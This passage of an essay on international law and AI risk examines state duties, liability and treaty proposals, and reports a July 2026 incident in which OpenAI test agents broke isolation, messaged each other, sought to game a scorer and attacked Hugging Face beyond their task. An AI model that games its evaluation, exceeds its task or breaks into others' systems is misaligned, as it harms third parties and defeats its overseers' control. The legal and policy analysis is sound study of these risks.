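The Court was more generous to victims in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during the war of 1998 to 2003. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, and the Court required it to prove that particular injuries there did not result from its failure to keep order. A state claiming compensation for harm caused by AI would want the burden of proof reversed in the same way, because most of the evidence would be in the state of origin. But the comparison is fairly weak, because an occupying army controls a district much more completely than a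 regulator controls a company.

A state that proves its case can demand that the breach stop and that the responsible state make full reparation, by restoring what the victims lost where possible and paying for the rest. Awards can be small. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $378,890.59 for digging channels and felling trees in a Costa Rican wetland. Costa Rica had asked for about $2.9 million for the environmental damage and received about $123,000 for it. Most of the award covered Costa Rica's expenses in monitoring and responding to the works, which the *Trail Smelter* tribunal had refused to reimburse in its own case. Reimbursing such expenses would help the victims of a computer break-in, who often spend most of their money on finding out what happened and rebuilding their machines.

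### Whether a breach requires harm

Lawyers disagree about whether a careless government has breached the duty before anyone suffers harm. Under Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. The Bosnia judgment applied this rule, holding that a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide.

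Coco and Dias think a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* principle only when an act contrary to another state's rights takes place. They think it breaches the no-harm rule only when harm actually occurs and the state of origin fails to compensate the victim. The compensation condition is hard to accept. A state normally owes compensation because it has already broken a rule, so prompt payment would settle the claim but would not show that the government had been careful.

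However, the International Court of Justice has found breaches without proof of significant harm. Costa Rica breached its duty to assess the road beside the San Juan River, and Uruguay breached its duties to inform and notify over the pulp mills. These rulings are compatible with Article 14(3), because a state must assess and notify by a certain time whether or not harm follows. In the road case, the Court dismissed Nicaragua's separate claim that Costa Rica had breached the duty not to cause harm, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

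Judge Joan Donoghue went further in a separate opinion in that case, arguing that a lack of diligence at the planning stage can make a state responsible even if no damage follows. Article 3 of the 2001 articles gives her some support, because it requires a state that cannot prevent harm to minimise the risk, and a state can fail to do that even if no harm occurs. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court also wrote that a state can be responsible whether or not its wrongful act causes damage. This supports her view, but the statement is general and leaves room for particular duties that a state breaches only when harm occurs.

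Under current law, an affected state has a sound complaint before any harm occurs if the government skipped a required assessment. If the government carried out the assessment but supervised the company badly, the complaint is doubtful until harm occurs.

### Strict liability and the 2006 principles

A duty of care does not entitle victims to compensation if an accident happens despite proper supervision. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) are meant to secure prompt and adequate compensation for these victims.

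The principles place the main liability on the operator and make it strict, meaning that no proof of fault is needed. The hospitals would have to show that the company's activity had damaged them, but the company could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. The principles also call for insurance or other financial security, and for industry or state funds to pay what the operator cannot. National law may limit the operator's liability, which makes the extra funds more important.

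The Commission thinks liability should fall on whoever is in command or control of the activity. In the overnight accident, that is clearly the company. It would be less clear after release, when a customer decides what the model works on but the developer's training has shaped how it behaves. States could settle this in advance, because the Commission accepts that a law or an agreement may make someone else liable.

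For AI, strict liability has an advantage over a duty of care because courts don't have to decide what a careful government would have required, when experts have no accepted standard for preventing misalignment. It leaves the developer, which knows most about its models, to work out which precautions cost less than the accidents they prevent. The developer also has a reason to look for better precautions, whereas a government that meets today's standard of care has no further legal duty.

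One objection concerns who should pay when the developer cannot. Tran suggests that AI regulation could borrow strict liability and pooled funds from fields such as nuclear power. But Tran asks what would justify using public money to back a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. A fund paid for by developers would avoid most of this objection, though it might be too small to cover the largest accidents.

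The 2006 principles are not binding, and the Commission did not examine which parts of them were already customary law. Like the 2001 articles, they require physical consequences, so the hospitals would face the same difficulty over lost records. The principles also do not make states strictly liable. According to the Commission, states have accepted strict liability essentially only for activities in outer space.

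### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a real accident resembled the invented one. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some recognised as they did so that the attack was outside their assigned task.

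METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) thought they were looking for the test's solutions. The motive is less certain than the events, because METR's investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. On either account, the agents were trying to score well on a test, which a ban on hostile purposes would not have covered.

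The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other online services. *Incroyable, Hugging Face n'était pas la seule victime de l'agent IA d'OpenAI* (Boero, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they compromised a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs as well.

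OpenAI had received warnings. Agents in training had begun leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the test environment, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In response to a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed the tests two days later. It did not detect suspicious activity from the attack until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

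### Applying the duty to the break-in

No published report places any of the harm outside the United States. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, and nobody has said where the owners of the five datasets or the holders of the other accounts were. A foreign victim is possible, but without evidence of one, transboundary harm was unproven and no other state had a claim.

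If Hugging Face had instead been a French company with all its servers and customers in France, and everything else had happened the same way, France would have been the affected state and the United States the state of origin.

France would have the most difficulty showing that the duty to prevent harm applied. The 2001 articles require physical consequences, so they would probably exclude a claim about agents that copied information and used credentials. France could rely on the wider *Corfu Channel* principle, but the United States does not accept that the principle creates a general obligation in cyberspace.

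If France overcame that, it would have to fault the American authorities and not just OpenAI. No federal statute required permission for such tests. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the incident to argue for better rules on sharing information. The United States would reply that California's SB 53 was already in force and that nobody had seen an attack like this before. It would have a better excuse than a government could offer after July 2026. Even so, testing a model with safeguards switched off to see whether it can break into computers is an obviously hazardous activity. A good government would at least have required someone to watch the tests closely, so France would have a reasonable case on this point, though not a certain one.

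The harm would probably count as significant, because Hugging Face could measure what it spent on investigators and new machines. But it would be modest, since nobody reported an injury and the public models were intact.

France could establish causation surprisingly easily. OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack and reports that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The United States could have required similar monitoring during tests without necessarily stopping OpenAI from measuring what the models could do. France could argue with some confidence that such a rule would have prevented the attack or ended it early.

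It would be harder to show that a duty to report incidents would have prevented the attack. A 72-hour deadline, counted from the alert of 5 July, would have required OpenAI to report by 8 July, three days before the intrusion began. A 15-day deadline, as in California's law, would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if the law covered incidents that had not yet harmed anyone outside the company and officials had acted on the report immediately.

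France would probably recover no more than the cost of the investigation and repairs. It might also have to wait while Hugging Face went through the American courts, because a government normally takes up a company's claim only after the company has tried the local courts. The International Law Commission would make an exception where the victim had no relevant connection with the responsible state. In fact, Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the break-in together, and many such disputes would probably never become claims between governments.

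### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

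California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any money it obtained improperly, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each person the company misled. The court orders would probably do more than the penalties to prevent another accident.

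The lawsuit would help both sides in the imagined French claim. The United States could present it as proof that an American authority enforces the law, as due diligence requires, although it came four months after the harm. France could quote the attorney general's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), though no court has found this. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply may earn the company some sympathy, but it also supports the view that the danger was foreseeable, and common practice has been a poor defence for a government since the *Alabama* award.

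European officials acted without waiting for proof of harm in Europe. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI for information about the break-in because it considered the documents the company had volunteered insufficient. It also asked Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not cover similar incidents in future. Either way, the officials could question the developers directly, without accusing the United States of anything.

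### Sandoz, Chernobyl and Cosmos 954

Past disasters suggest that the duty of prevention by itself rarely produces compensation. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in November 1986, chemicals killed some 150,000 eels in the Rhine, and waterworks downstream had to stop drawing from the river. Switzerland had acknowledged its lack of diligence, but none of the countries downstream brought a case against it, although they had an unusually good one. The company paid about 43 million Swiss francs to settle claims from Switzerland, France, West Germany and the Netherlands.

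The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 did far more damage. The Soviet government announced it only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. No state brought a claim, even though the Soviet Union had a dangerous reactor and did not promptly warn its neighbours. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main treaties on liability for nuclear accidents and would not have agreed to go to court. Governments with reactors also had reason to avoid setting a precedent. Where people in other countries were compensated, their own governments paid. Britain restricted the movement of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms, paid farmers £1.30 for each sheep that had to be checked, and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

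Canada received compensation after a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, fell on its territory in January 1978. The satellite carried a small nuclear reactor, which scattered radioactive debris across the north-west of the country. Both states belonged to the 1972 Space Liability Convention, under which a state that launches an object is absolutely liable for damage it does on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. Canada spent nearly 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, claimed just over 6 million, and in 1981 accepted 3 million, which the Soviet Union paid without admitting liability.

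Three cases are limited evidence, and politics influenced all of them. States may also have made no claims over Chernobyl because they doubted they would be paid, not because they thought the Soviet Union had done nothing wrong. The disaster did lead governments to adopt two treaties within five months, one requiring early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. But in the two cases where foreign victims received money, it came from the company or from a government bound by a strict-liability treaty. Victims of an AI accident might be paid by a company, but not by a government under such a treaty, since states have no liability treaty for AI.

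### Who can complain when every state is at risk

The country whose hospitals were harmed in the overnight accident can complain on that ground. A model that could break out anywhere puts every state at risk, but a state that has not been harmed must show why it is entitled to complain. Under the articles on state responsibility, any state can complain about the breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. These obligations are called *erga omnes*, and the standard example is the ban on genocide. The complaining state can demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, but it cannot claim money for itself.

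Article 7 of the Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, allows any state to invoke another's responsibility for failing to prevent environmental harm in these areas, and to take lawful action to make it comply. Under the climate opinion, states' duties to protect the climate are also *erga omnes*, or owed to all states.

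The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and it defines the environment as natural elements such as water, air and wildlife. It does not cover people or computers on land. A government worried about AI could reasonably argue that a threat to everyone's life concerns the international community at least as much as a threat to the deep seabed does, but that argument goes further than the resolution. Because the Institut is a private body, even its rules for the high seas are proposals about what the law is.

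A state at risk may not need the *erga omnes* argument to complain about procedure. If an assessment showed that a model endangered computers in nearly every country and the government notified none of them, each could complain that it was owed notice and did not receive it. The remedy would probably be a declaration of breach, as in the pulp mills case, but a state could bring the complaint before any harm occurred.

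### Finding a court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They may consent for a single case, through a treaty, or by a declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in advance. The United States ended its declaration in 1985, during a case Nicaragua brought over American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaragua's harbours. The People's Republic of China has never made one. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can therefore normally refuse the Court's jurisdiction. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, so in the imagined Hugging Face case neither side would have accepted compulsory jurisdiction.

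Winning a case would not guarantee payment either. In 1986 the Court held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 before the Court had set the amount.

The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the countries concerned, as it did over nuclear weapons and climate change. In an opinion on AI, the Court could settle whether the duty to prevent harm covers software and what standard of care it requires, but it could not award compensation. A state of origin might also agree to arbitration, as Canada did over the Trail smelter, if it wanted to keep good relations with a neighbour.

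The hospitals' most practical course would be to sue the company, either in their own country or in the country where it trained the model. The 2006 principles favour this kind of claim, and under them states should give foreign victims the same access to their courts as their own citizens have. The hospitals would not have to show that a government had been careless, and a company with foreign customers has assets that a court can reach. Suing the government of the state of origin in the hospitals' own country would usually fail, because states are generally immune from such claims.

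### Harm that nobody could repair

All these remedies depend on someone being able to pay. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage in other countries, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. Strict liability would give it a financial reason to spend up to $1 million on preventing the disaster, when precautions costing hundreds of times as much could be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the whole sum. Tran points out that the worst cross-border AI disasters would also exceed what any single state could remedy.

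In its commentary on the 2001 articles, the International Law Commission also gave a reason for preferring prevention: compensation often cannot restore the situation that existed before an accident. The hospitals might rebuild their records from backups, with compensation covering the cost, but it could not bring back millions of people who had died. After an extinction, nobody would be left to claim or receive compensation.

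The dispute over Article 14(3) matters most for disasters of this kind. If a state breaches its duty only when the harm occurs, no court could rule on the breach until it was too late to help. Other governments would have to rely on duties a state can breach beforehand, above all the duty to assess the risk.

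## The duty compared with AI bans and limits on training

The duty to prevent transboundary harm offers little to people who fear an irreparable catastrophe, because there may be no breach until harm occurs. Many of them want governments to forbid certain AI systems, or training above a certain scale, before anyone gets hurt. Such rules would not require anyone to show what the developer intended, whereas the purpose criteria of the weapons conventions do. Good supervision would not be a defence under these rules, although it is under the duty of prevention.

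### A limit on the scale of training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published one of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) call for the United States and China to lead a halt that could last for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think it could plausibly cause human extinction if misaligned, and that developers are not on course to solve alignment before building it.

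The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It is also lower than the computation used to train some models that anyone could download in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

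A fixed limit would soon become too lax, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 today in a little over four years. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limit last.

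Inspectors would enforce the limit on training by tracking chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. They would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings. Research is harder to monitor, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Inspectors would monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

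*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, puts similar ideas into treaty articles. A developer would submit its code before a medium-sized run, and the run would count as approved if the new international agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could pause a run that showed worrying behaviour. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove that purpose.

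### Bans on what a system can do

The best-known call for a ban sets no numerical threshold. On 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full statement, under which the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

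The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's reading brings the statement closer to the duty of prevention, but the statement is still stricter. Under the duty, a government can exercise due diligence while scientists disagree, and it must inform the public about a dangerous activity but doesn't need the public's consent.

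The statement also provides no way to tell whether a training run is about to produce superintelligence, so lawmakers would need something they could check beforehand. Scher and colleagues chose computing power, and present their agreement as one way to put the statement into practice.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and since signed by more than 300 prominent figures, urges governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Some of its examples concern how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance or to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern the systems themselves, and might bar developers from building one that can copy or significantly improve itself without authorisation, or one that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of it. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves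 the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

Bans on AI behavior will be difficult to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, considers a rule against systems that seek power. A model that tries to get more computing time to finish a harmless job is seeking resources, and it is hard to say when the rule would forbid that. Self-copying is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

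### Three models under four rules

| Rule | What triggers it | What someone must prove | Who checks | If a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based ban | A forbidden aim | The aim, usually inferred from conduct | Inspectors for chemical weapons; no inspectorate for biological ones | A treaty binds only its members, unless the ban becomes custom |
| Ban on capabilities or behaviours | A listed ability or act | That the model crosses the line or, in strict versions, that it will not | National regulators, perhaps with an international body | A treaty binds only its members |
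| Limit on training | Computing operations above a set number | The size of the run | International inspectors who track chips | Sanctions and, in the draft treaty, sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Duty of prevention | A risk of significant harm abroad | That the government took too little care | The state of origin, and sometimes a court later | Custom still binds it, but usually no court can hear the case |

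Suppose a government trains a model to black out a neighbour's power grid in a war. A purpose-based ban fits this case best, since orders and target lists would show the aim. A red line against attacks on critical infrastructure could also cover it. A limit on training could miss it, because the government might adapt an existing model, and it would not have to report the adaptation if that took fewer than 10^22 operations. The duty of prevention also fits poorly, since other rules govern deliberate attacks by states. The duty would matter more if a criminal gang were building the weapon, or if the model might escape from the laboratory.

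Governments still find it hard to agree on AI weapons. *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (Legal AF, 2026) reports that a November conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. That month, a UN committee had voted 163 to 5 on the subject.

A purpose-based ban would not apply to the overnight accident, because the company had no forbidden purpose, but a rule against entering computers without the owner's permission would apply whatever anyone intended. If lawmakers banned the ability to break in, they would outlaw most useful programming assistants, because the model used ordinary skills that customers pay for. The cyber example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* avoids this problem by forbidding the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, but it would not cover the accident because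 the company had not released its model.

A limit on training would have prevented the accident if training the model had taken more than 10^24 operations, and an inspector could have checked compliance without knowing how the model behaved. The limit would not have helped if the company had used an older model that the agreement left in service, because a model does not need to be superintelligent to find a password in a file. Under the duty of prevention, the size of the model would matter less than whether the government had required isolated machines and checks for old login details.

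The rules differ most when testing cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a model passes every test, but its developers suspect that it behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The company's purpose is innocent, so a purpose-based ban would not apply. The effect of a behavioural red line would depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the model will cross the line, the company may proceed. According to the OECD essay, developers should have to show in advance that it will not, though for many current language models "probably they cannot". That version of the ban would stop much of the industry until somebody found a safer way to build AI.

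The essay defends this result by comparing AI with nuclear power, where operators must show that the probability of failure is very low before they start, even if they do not yet know how to achieve this. On this view, the standard should depend on how much protection people need rather than on what developers can do. Due diligence is less strict, because it requires a government to do only what it reasonably can. For the untestable model, it would probably require containment and gradual access, with the government of the state of origin being the first to judge whether these were enough.

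A limit on training applies regardless of how the model would behave. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit has to come early because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. But a limit also stops many models that would have done no harm.

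Every treaty faces the problem that states can decline to join. The draft treaty would let members respond to a state building superintelligence, even one that had never joined, with trade restrictions, then with cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. It justifies this as self-defence, but the legal argument is weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and many governments reject it against a danger that is not yet imminent. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it. Without the Security Council's authorisation, a military strike on such a state would probably be illegal. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

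### What the duty has in its favour

The strongest argument for the duty is that it arguably binds states already. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A customary duty does not require a new agreement, though the United States also denies that a general duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace.

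On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can already ask the US government what precautions it had required of OpenAI, but to have a legal claim it would have to show that the access caused significant harm or violated one of its rights.

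The duty also needs no list of forbidden systems. A government could be at fault for ignoring a model that takes over other people's machines, even if nobody had defined power-seeking. If a new method made small training runs dangerous, a limit based on computing power would not cover them until members changed the threshold. Under the duty, governments would have to respond as soon as they learned of the danger or should have learned of it. Scher and colleagues regard such a method as a serious threat to their own agreement. They cite an earlier study's estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years' progress at once.

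Another advantage of a broad duty of care over AI is that governments may tolerate it, because it leaves them to choose the means. Chesterman writes that, in international law generally, fewer states would adhere to stricter laws or join stronger institutions.

### Why it may not slow a race

That freedom is also the duty's main weakness. A company planning a training run of 10^25 operations can tell that it would break MIRI's limit, but not whether its government would be careless to allow it. Two honest governments might disagree on that question. A government that wants to do little can take advantage of this vagueness, especially as it may weigh the industry's economic value against other countries' safety. The duty also doesn't let affected states veto a run or send their own inspectors.

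The duty also falls on each state separately, while much of the danger comes from competition between them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies warn that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. A government could meet its duty by requiring isolation, monitoring and regular assessments while its companies trained more capable models every few months. If its rivals did the same, all of them would have met the duty, but they might still reach superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it.

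A verified limit deals with this problem directly, because each side can see that the other has stopped. But MIRI's proposal depends on the United States and China both agreeing to a very intrusive system. The duty to prevent harm is weak, but it already exists, so it may do more good than a stronger agreement that states haven't made, at least for accidents that ordinary precautions could prevent. That argument is much less persuasive for a race to superintelligence, because modest precautions might not change the outcome even if every government took them.

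### Whether due diligence can require a ban

Defenders of the duty can reply that a careful government has to refuse permission if no lesser measure would reduce a risk to a tolerable level.

According to Chesterman, biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the new technique of gene-splicing agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. They deferred some high-risk experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment, which in practice prohibited them. Many countries soon adopted the guidelines as law or as a condition of funding. A government could apply the same principle to AI training by refusing permission to train a model that its developer could not contain. But Chesterman points out that almost all the biologists worked for public institutions and trusted one another to respect a moratorium. AI developers have much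 less reason to trust one another.

The International Court of Justice came close to considering such a ban in the 1970s. Australia and New Zealand asked it to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In June 1973 the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on the two countries' territory while the case continued. France tested anyway, then announced that it would move its tests underground, and in December 1974 the Court decided there was nothing left to rule on. The case therefore never established that a duty to neighbours can prohibit an activity. An effective measure short of a ban was also available, since testing underground contained most of the fallout.

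For AI, the outcome depends on whether lesser measures are enough, and experts disagree about that. Scher and colleagues think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence for now. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, would rely on monitoring and limited access. The state of origin first decides whether lesser measures are enough, and a state that disagrees normally has to prove its case. The reply is sound in principle, but in practice it will mostly persuade governments that already accept the more pessimistic view. A treaty that set a numerical limit on training would spare its members this argument over every model.

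A reluctant government might add that refusal would achieve nothing, because a rival would train the same model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar excuse in the Bosnia genocide case, because several states acting together might have succeeded where one would have failed. The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention, but its reasoning fits a race between two leading countries well. But due diligence would halt training only if both governments judged the danger alike at about the same time, and neither would have inspectors to confirm that the other had stopped.

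### How Europe put numbers on acid rain

States can use both a general duty and a precise limit. They have sometimes started with the duty and added the limit later, as they did with air pollution in Europe.

By the 1970s, sulphur from British and continental power stations was making Scandinavian lakes too acidic for fish. In 1979, countries from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. They promised to limit pollution and, "as far as possible", gradually reduce and prevent it. The convention set no numerical targets and, according to a footnote, contained no rule on liability for damage. Its obligations were, if anything, weaker than the duty to prevent transboundary harm.

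But the convention gave governments a body that met every year and a shared network of monitoring stations. With the measurements and computer models, scientists could estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of the others. West Germany resisted binding cuts until the early 1980s, when reports that its own forests were dying changed its position. Twenty-one states signed a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, in 1985. It committed them to cut their sulphur emissions, or the flow of sulphur across their borders, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

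Britain did join the second sulphur protocol, adopted in 1994, which replaced the flat percentage with a separate limit for each country, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb.

Members of the 1985 protocol together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993. The political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova later found that the protocol had no discernible effect, which suggests that its members would have made the cuts anyway. The general promise of 1979 deserves even less credit as law. The measurements that came with it were probably more useful, because a government could no longer deny where its sulphur went.

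### Why limits on CFCs came so quickly

Governments moved faster to protect the ozone layer from CFCs. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which obliged them to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the layer. The 2001 articles use almost the same phrase. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. Each side favoured a rule close to its own domestic one. They failed to agree, so the convention contained a plan to keep negotiating instead of limits on CFCs.

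In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs in developed countries by the end of the century. They later changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. They agreed to the original limits before scientists had conclusive evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

Several things made the agreement possible. Only a few companies produced most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if the market justified it. Members restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed outside, which made staying outside expensive. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists reviewed the evidence regularly, and members could tighten the existing limits by a vote that bound all of them. Chesterman contrasts this success with much slower progress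 on climate change, and thinks global action is easiest when the goal is narrow and shared.

MIRI's proposals resemble the Montreal Protocol in several ways. Few companies train frontier models, and few factories make their chips. The draft treaty would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join. The head of its agency could change the limits immediately, but keeping a change beyond 30 days would require approval from a majority of the treaty's council.

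The biggest difference between AI and industrial pollutants is whether substitutes can do the same job. A refrigerator with a new gas still keeps food cold. Hardin quotes supporters of the superintelligence statement who propose controllable tools for medicine, science and education instead, and MIRI's agreement would allow such tools. They would satisfy a hospital that wants better diagnoses, but not a company that hopes to automate most human work. Governments also have no measurements of misalignment comparable to those for sulphur.

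### What governments agreed in 2026

By December 2026, governments were much closer to the general promises of 1979 than to the limits of 1987. On 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Replying for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call in *Statement* but wanted practical solutions.

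The next day the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two months later a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The European objection suggests that even governments that favour regulation disagree about where to negotiate it.

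The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, issued in Paris in November and published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), comes closest to the reasoning behind the duty of prevention. The participating governments accept that the risks of frontier models are "inherently global", so none of them could now plausibly claim not to have known that the danger crosses borders. They also acknowledge a collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions. But the declaration is a diplomatic statement rather than a treaty, and a shared responsibility is not a legal duty that each state owes to the others.

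The United States and China have agreed on less, but their agreements may prove more useful. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the two presidents also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That rule covers use and would not affect a company's training run. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule will work.

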